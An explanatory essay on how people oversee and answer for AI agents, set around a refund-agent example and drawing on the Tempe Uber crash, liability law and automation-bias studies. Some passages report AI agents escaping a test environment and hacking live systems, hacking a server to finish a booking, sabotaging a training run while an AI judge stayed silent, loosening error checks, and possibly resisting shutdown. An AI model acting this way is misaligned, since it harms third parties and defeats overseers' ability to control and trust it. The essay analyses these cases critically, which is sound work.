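People probably pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that users read plans and think about them, though the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, since they may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Users can also judge a plan to delete old customer records more easily than the command that would delete them.

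Approving a plan does not show whether the agent carried it out properly, so the reviewer also needs to see the result and evidence that could reveal a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems should show what the passed checks establish and highlight the requirements that nobody has tested. If the refund agent pays as soon as a customer prints a return label, a green tick beside "item returned" would hide the mistake, but "label printed, no parcel received" would let almost any employee see it.

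The evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience or skill in Python made programmers more accurate. Knowledge of the work probably matters most when a reviewer has to think of what could go wrong, as with the charge and the equal refund. But a shop shouldn't assume its most senior employee is its best reviewer without testing them on planted errors.

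Reviewers also need time to catch mistakes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time went on fixing it. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had nothing to fix, but still took longer to recognise an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds).

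The more decisions a person has to review, the less time they can spend on each. The best of Hossain and colleagues' displays took 33 seconds per decision, so an employee with 200 requests a day would need almost two hours to review them. In the same time, they could spend five and a half minutes on each of 20 larger decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends assigning review to people with the relevant expertise and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. An employee whose bonus depends on closing 200 claims a day may only glance at even a very good display.

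## Who answers when a shared decision goes wrong

An AI refund agent refuses a valid claim for a broken kettle, and an employee approves the refusal as one of 200 that day. When the customer complains, the manager could blame the employee, the engineer who set up the agent, the company that supplied it, or nobody. Philosophers usually hold people responsible only if they had control over the outcome, knew what was happening and had a fair chance to act otherwise.

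Automation can weaken all three conditions. The employee has less control once the agent settles small claims on its own. They know less if they see a two-line summary instead of the customer's photographs. And with only 20 seconds for each decision, they could have opened any one photograph but not all 200, so it is only partly true that they could have caught the mistake.

How much this matters depends on what is at stake for the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The shop may therefore owe the customer the price of a kettle even if no individual deserves blame.

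### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the user is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn from instructions, even unwritten ones, what the product will do, and so take over control of it from the manufacturer.

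A machine that learns while it is in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. No operator chose to leave her there, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines.

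Matthias also considers having an expert confirm every decision and take responsibility for it. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that nobody would need the program if a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis.

Unlike the elevator, the language model behind an agent usually doesn't change as the agent works. But the shop still can't tell from the instructions how the agent will treat a particular claim, so much of the argument applies here too.

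But responsibility doesn't require as much foresight as the argument assumes. A shop whose tests show that its agent gets 5% of claims wrong can expect about 500 errors in the next 10,000 claims, even if it can't predict which ones. If it lets the agent settle all of them unchecked, it is responsible for that choice. Matthias comes close to this point in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate question.

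A smaller gap remains for harm that nobody could reasonably have guarded against. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are no one's fault, through taxes and insurance. Compensation can repay the customer, but accountability also requires someone to explain what happened.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent the gap. They take the term "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep control but few could say what that involved. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't meaningfully control it. Even someone with the power to intervene may not understand the system, or may be unable to react well in the circumstances.

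They propose two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to people's relevant reasons and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. In one of their examples, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A refund agent that pays as soon as a customer prints a return label has the same defect. The shop's reason for paying is that the goods came back, but the agent responds only to the label.

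The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it might affect others. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The choice that makes someone responsible may come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for deciding to drink and drive. By the same reasoning, a manager who knowingly gives an employee more claims than anyone could check may be responsible for a mistake the employee had no real chance of catching.

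Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say users have a duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot should check the aircraft's systems before relying on them, and designers should make such checks practical. Employees at the refund desk could hardly meet this duty if nobody had told them at what point the warehouse software marks an item "returned".

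On this account, a person can control a system without approving every action, which fits Shneiderman's view that high automation and high human control can go together. But the conditions don't settle which reasons the system should track. An agent that refuses every borderline claim may track the shop's wish to save money while ignoring what its customers are owed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing the relevant reasons is a moral judgement, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. Tracing also requires at least one responsible person but provides no way to divide responsibility among several.

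### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often settle that division by blaming whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish worries that responsibility will fall on someone who had little control over what happened.

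One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor because they believed it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Plant managers had also put up with a recurring filter problem instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it. Early headlines nonetheless blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the control room's designers and the plant's managers shared control over what happened.

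She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer error. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the software.

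Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. It also matters what the operator could have known. The Therac-25 technicians could have learned of the error only from patients who complained of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could see that something was wrong. An employee who approves a wrong refusal is at risk of being blamed, because the shop's log shows their name beside the decision but may not show that the approval screen left out the photograph.

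### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The case is a useful test of all three ideas because investigators recorded in detail what the car, the operator and the company each did.

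The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

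The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The company had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other.

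Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that her personal phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip and that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put it. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said instead that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

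The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed. The company had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Yet Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 of them doing so, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

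| | What the NTSB found | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Was watching her phone instead of the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Managed risks poorly and did not supervise operators effectively | Settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, but faced no criminal charge |
| Arizona's transport department | Did not oversee tests sufficiently | The NTSB urged the state to have experts review each application to test |

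The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, as a contributing factor. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors had to decide separately whom to charge. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reports that Polk recommended further investigation of Vasquez. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence in July 2023. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.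 The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

The case is a weak example of a responsibility gap because Uber knew the general danger well. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting pedestrians outside crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters.

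The theory of meaningful human control explains more. The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to an obvious reason to slow down. As with the drunk driver, tracing leads back to earlier choices. These include Vasquez's decision to stream a show and Uber's decision to rely on one operator whom it barely supervised. But the theory does not provide a way to divide the blame between them.

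Elish discussed the crash before prosecutors had charged anyone. Her theory fits the criminal case fairly well, since Vasquez was the only person convicted and the police chief had suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. It fits less well because Vasquez had real control over the outcome, with training, a clear view and enough time to stop the car. Uber also faced consequences, including the settlement and the loss of its Arizona programme. Vasquez therefore seems to have deserved some of the blame, but not all of it.

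Uber's later changes suggest that the company had more power than any single operator to prevent another crash. It put a second operator back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures help even when the driver is tempted by a phone.

### Whether consequences can deter an AI agent

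Unlike Vasquez, an AI agent has nothing to lose. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that this removes one of the usual grounds for delegating work. A scientist tempted to loosen an error check so that a failed simulation will finish knows that being caught by colleagues could harm their career. An agent assigned to rescue the same simulation has no career or reputation. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down the agent, but DeBardeleben sees these as repairs, not as consequences that it weighed before acting. The people around the agent bear the consequences, a mismatch he calls accountability asymmetry.

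DeBardeleben doesn't think a better understanding of consequences solves the problem. An agent may correctly predict that loosening a check will hide a fault, and do it anyway because its task is to finish the run. Future systems might care about their own continued operation, which could make penalties effective. But he warns that such a system would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist shutdown.

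One of DeBardeleben's examples is an incident from July 2026, in which an agent in an internal OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model went "rogue". OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse them, and had relied on a barrier that failed. In his view, the people who made those choices are accountable.

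DeBardeleben accepts much of the argument that organisational liability is enough. Nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to fear punishment. Courts and regulators hold companies responsible, which gives companies a reason to build safe products and use them carefully. But DeBardeleben argues that liability affects an agent's action only if the company turns it into controls that operate beforehand, since a lawsuit after the fact does not stop an agent from submitting a corrupted simulation.

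DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. A second AI model is not automatically an independent check. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge that reviewed its record did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A reviewer therefore needs different information, a different task or a different design. He claims only that this makes unnoticed failures less likely, since different models can share blind spots.

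The two sides are closer than they first appear. A company that expects to pay for mistakes does have a reason to install controls in advance, so liability can work before the harm as well as after it. How well it works depends on how much of the harm the company actually pays for. If s is that share, H is the harm a control would prevent, and c is what the control costs, the company saves money by installing it only if:

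s × H > c

Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses 200 valid claims a month, worth $60 each, so customers lose $12,000. A check that costs $3,000 a month would prevent 80% of this loss, or $9,600. If every wronged customer recovered their money from the shop, the check would pay for itself. But if only one in ten did, it would save the shop $960. The shop would have to pay for about 31% of the harm before liability alone made the check worthwhile.

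Organisational liability may be enough for a plane crash, which everyone notices, but probably not for thousands of small mistakes that few people pursue. Reputation may add some pressure, but only if customers realise they have been wronged.

DeBardeleben may also overrate personal consequences, although he concedes that they often exert only weak pressure. Uber had dismissed nine operators for using their phones, and Vasquez used hers anyway. People can know about a penalty and still not think about it during a long, uneventful drive.

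### Whom managers blame

Many companies have not settled who would answer for an agent's mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. When asked who is responsible for a consequential error, about a quarter each named the employee using the AI, the employee's manager and the risk team. Roughly one in ten named the vendor, and about as many didn't know.

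The answers suggest that companies have no common default for who is responsible. They don't prove that individual companies are confused, since respondents from different companies could each be right about their own. If an employee expects the risk team to answer for an error and the risk team expects the employee to, neither has much reason to look for it.

Entrepreneur also reports a case that an executive at a monitoring-software company described to Bloomberg. An employee of a large US retailer set up AI to email customers but made an error in its instructions. In less than six hours, the AI emailed over 18,000 people about nonexistent refunds and cancellations. The employee wrote the instructions, but somebody else presumably decided to let one employee email that many customers without a second check.

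### What the law requires

Courts readily reject a company's attempt to blame its own software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts that the chatbot wrongly told him he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to give him the discount and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot, not the airline, was legally responsible for the wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this "remarkable submission" because the chatbot was only part of Air Canada's site, and it ordered the airline to pay.

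The case was simple because one company ran the website, sold the ticket and kept the money. An agent that acts across several companies' systems raises harder questions, which a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took up in a discussion paper in May 2026. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a personal assistant agent to book a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. The agent's reasoning record describes the hack as a serious step that it would normally ask her about first, but it went ahead because it judged that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

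People whose data leaked would ordinarily have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their loss. Each step is difficult here. The developer of the model has probably never heard of the company whose server the agent attacked. The cause might be the user's instruction, a gap in the agent provider's safety rules, or something the model learned in training. Finding out would require logs and code that an ordinary person can't obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the more general point that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible.

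Foresight is another obstacle. The Business Times explains that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, but doubts that anyone would foresee a request to book a class leading to a cyberattack. That doubt is less convincing now that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into real systems during tests. A company that gives an agent broad access can no longer easily claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

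In an earlier Singaporean case, Quoine v B2C2, trading software had exchanged cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had intended. That approach suited a program that did exactly what its instructions specified, but it is less useful for an agent whose developers did not write a rule for each decision.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these disputes by making a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The Business Times objects that this would remove the reason to test agents properly, because a careful company would pay the same as a careless one. The two would pay the same for any single accident, but a company that tests well should have fewer accidents and so pay less overall. A stronger objection is that the company made to pay may not be the one best placed to prevent the harm.

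The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers help injured people who can't access a system's logs or code.

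The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it could help a patient injured by a faulty medical AI but not a customer wrongly refused a refund. It is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a shop that only uses an AI agent would usually answer to its customers under contract and consumer law.

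### Whether accountability makes people check better

Employers name a responsible employee in the hope that this person will check more carefully. This makes some sense, because an employee who has to answer for errors feels more of the loss from each one.

Much of the direct evidence comes from 1990s research on automation in aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a danger zone. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them, but it gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for those without it.

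The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. Overall, students with the aid still gave more correct responses, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. They needed a way to catch the aid's mistakes without losing that benefit.

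Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability as a remedy. Participants made fewer of both kinds of error when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier series of studies, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable.

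Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in modern cockpits where they could make automation-related errors. Holding pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

This second result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the researchers looked for it afterwards and could not assign pilots to feel accountable. Some pilots may both feel accountable and check more because they are conscientious. Pilots also answer for their flights every working day, so an experimenter's extra demand may have added little, whereas students in a laboratory are not normally held accountable for what they do there. An employee who reviews refunds is probably more accountable than the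 students but less so than the pilots.

In a later thesis, Wilkins cites the 2000 study and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with automation. None of these experiments involved an AI agent that plans its own work and explains itself in fluent prose.

What people are accountable for probably matters as much as whether they are accountable. An employee accountable for correct refunds has a reason to open the photograph, while one accountable for closing claims quickly has a reason not to. Holding people accountable also doesn't give them skill or information they lack. The programmers who recognised only about half of the incorrect statements about AI-written code were not obviously careless, and threatening to discipline them might have made them slower or more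 likely to reject correct statements too. If the employee who approved the kettle refusal had 20 seconds and no photograph, putting their name on the decision would mainly have helped the manager assign blame.

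## What changes as the AI is given more autonomy

An employee who has 20 seconds for each of 200 refunds a day can't check them properly. The shop could give the employee fewer claims, or it could let the AI agent pay refunds without approval while the employee monitors the payments for signs of trouble. If that goes well, the shop may replace this monitoring with a weekly audit of a sample of claims. At each step the agent gains autonomy, and people see less of its work, and see it later.

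### From approving to watching to auditing

While the employee approves every refund, they can stop a mistake before any money leaves the shop. Their corrections show how reliable the agent is, at least for the mistakes they notice. Seeing how it handles each kind of claim gives them a good basis for calibrated trust, though hundreds of routine approvals may dull their attention. A named person makes every decision, even if they have only a few seconds to make it.

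Once the employee only watches, most refunds go out before anyone has read them, so they are about as reliable as the agent itself. Safety then depends on how soon the employee notices a problem and whether the shop can undo it. The shop can ask for an overpayment back, but it can't undo sending a customer's address to a stranger. Trust tends to grow, because an unnoticed mistake looks the same as a success. Accountability is harder to assign, because the employee answers for failing to step in but couldn't have checked every payment.

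Someone supervising an agent also has to notice the failures that matter. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, such as exceeding the authority a user gave or misreporting what the agent had done, and then surveyed 73 experienced users. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, though these ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't, so an employee who has never seen the agent go badly wrong may be poorly prepared to supervise it.

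Suppose the shop moves to a weekly audit of 100 claims out of 2,000, and a fault makes the agent mishandle 1% of claims, or 20 a week. Each bad claim has a 5% chance of being sampled, so the weekly audit has about a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^20). If the auditor recognises a bad claim only half the time, the chance of finding the fault falls to about 40% a week. On average, the fault would last two and a half weeks and affect about 50 customers before the auditor found it.

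An audit can stop harm from recurring but can't prevent the first instance, so safety depends on the limits the shop set beforehand. Audits and complaints are the shop's main measures of reliability. Trust now depends on audit results instead of personal experience. That could make it more accurate, because a random sample is better evidence than an employee's impression of the last few hundred drafts. Accountability moves to the manager who chose the limits and the size of the audit. The manager can explain a wrong refund only if the records include what the agent saw.

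### How people supervise agents as they gain experience

Software developers have already begun to move from approving an AI's actions to watching it work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

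Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Among the customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic interprets this as more targeted oversight, in which users stop approving routine steps and intervene when something goes wrong. Fewer interventions don't necessarily lead to worse work. Inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

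The figures are also consistent with a loss of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even these users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and many interruptions aren't corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone.

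The rise in interruptions is hard to interpret for other reasons too. A new user who rejects a command at the approval prompt has no need to interrupt it, so experienced users may be making the same corrections later. Automatic approval and interruptions both rise with experience on average, but these averages don't show whether the same people do both. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never wanted.

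The gap between simple and complex tasks is also inconclusive, because complex tasks have too many steps for people to approve one by one and may come mostly from experienced users. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was.

The favourable reading is plausible for coding, because a developer can run the program and see whether it works. It is less plausible for the refund desk, where nobody can tell a wrong refusal from a right one without opening the photograph. Anthropic similarly expects that the shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

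The agent does some of the supervising itself by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. If it misreads an order record without noticing, it has no reason to ask.

### How reliability can wear away the ability to intervene

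People who seldom intervene may also lose the ability to do it well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, often including emergencies. But operators keep their skills through practice, which automation takes away. After months of monitoring, a skilled operator may have lost those skills by the time something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

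The same could happen at the refund desk. The agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the employee reasonably trusts it more. They check fewer drafts, so they seldom compare a photograph with the shop's policy themselves. After a year they are slower at it and miss more. Then the agent starts mishandling a new type of claim. The head of customer service has to answer for the result, but nobody in the department can confidently settle such claims by hand or explain what the agent is doing wrong.

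This loop can be hard to reverse. A $2 check that catches 80% of $40 errors is worthwhile only while the agent gets more than 6.25% of claims wrong. Suppose lack of practice raises the cost of a check to $3 and lowers the detection rate to 50%. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 15% ($3 ÷ (0.5 × $40)). If an update pushes the agent's error rate back up to 10%, an employee who once had good reason to check every draft at that rate no longer has one. The shop would have to retrain people before checking was worthwhile again.

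*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that training could further weaken human review. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such output, and mistakes will become even harder to notice. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

People who watch an agent work may not stay attentive or keep their skills. Drawing on earlier studies, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks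 the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

Some of these difficulties are milder for a shop than for a pilot, because a shop can pause its agent and spend a day working out what is wrong. Pausing it is much less useful if nobody can do the work in the meantime. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. An employee who has only ever watched the refund agent would likewise lack the skills to handle refunds.

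Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. At the refund desk, employees could settle a few claims each day without seeing the agent's draft, which would also show the shop whether they can still settle claims on their own.

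### Evidence of skill loss in colonoscopy

There is little direct evidence that working with AI makes people worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that tested this in clinical practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

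The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

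This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed, but they were too rare for a firm conclusion.

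Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors shift their effort when software reliably does part of a task. Doctors may spend less time scanning each image and more time exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this shift is dangerous only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skill disappear, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

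A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
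|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

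The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That fits a change of habit better than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to software pointing out growths may search less actively on days when it is off. A change of habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

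If the effect is real, trials can also overstate how much AI helps. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI. Once they are used to working with AI, they find them in 30% of patients with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing the two at that point would show a gain of eight percentage points, although the detection rate has risen by only two since before AI was introduced. A shop that tests its refund desk by switching the AI agent off for a week could make the same mistake.

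### Supervising many agents, and agents that supervise agents

The shop might run several agents and have one employee supervise them all. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively the span of control. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to depend on the goal and the field, with sensitive work needing closer supervision, but don't give one.

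An employee who supervises several agents can quickly run out of time to watch their work. As a rough calculation, suppose each agent handles 60 claims an hour and escalates 5% of them, and the employee needs four minutes for each escalated claim. One agent's escalations take 12 minutes of the employee's hour, so five agents' escalations take all of it. With four agents, the employee has 12 minutes left to watch the other 228 claims, or about three seconds for each.

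This problem remains even when agents need less help. If they escalate only 1% of claims, the employee can handle the escalations from 20 agents in 48 minutes. That leaves 12 minutes of the hour for the other 1,188 claims, or about 0.6 seconds each. Someone who looked only at the escalations would think the employee was coping with 20 agents, but the employee sees almost nothing of what they do.

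Agents may also pass work to one another, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a person's intent can get lost when they do. They use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. This zone is wide for AI agents, since they tend to comply with any request that their safety rules don't forbid. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through several agents without any of them challenging it.

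Suppose the head of customer service asks an AI agent to reduce refund fraud. That agent tells a second one to be strict about claims with weak evidence, and the second tells a third to refuse any claim without a photograph. A customer with a broken phone camera then gets a refusal that nobody at the shop wanted. Each agent followed its instructions, and each instruction looks reasonable in the log, so it is hard to say which step was the mistake.

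Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then either challenge it or ask a person. This would help, but every question takes some of the supervisor's time. A long chain of cautious agents could easily use up the attention the shop hoped to save.

### Why the workflow matters as well as the model

Each of the four requirements depends partly on things outside the AI model. The refund agent can't be reliable if the warehouse software marks goods as "returned" before they arrive. Its safety depends on how much money its permissions let it spend. Employees can't judge how much to trust it without time to look at the evidence. Nobody can properly answer for the agent without records of its decisions and the authority to stop it. A better model may make some of these things matter less, but the organization would still have to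 give a manager the authority to switch the agent off.

A shop that improves one requirement in isolation may also weaken another.

| Change | What it improves | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | Reliability | Staff check less and lose practice, so they are less able to step in |
| The agent works around faulty tools | Reliability | Nobody learns of the fault until it is serious |
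| An employee must approve every payment | Safety, if they read each one | Approval becomes a habit, and managers trust a check that catches little |
| Every decision has a named owner | Accountability, if the owner can act | An owner without time or authority takes the blame for others' choices |

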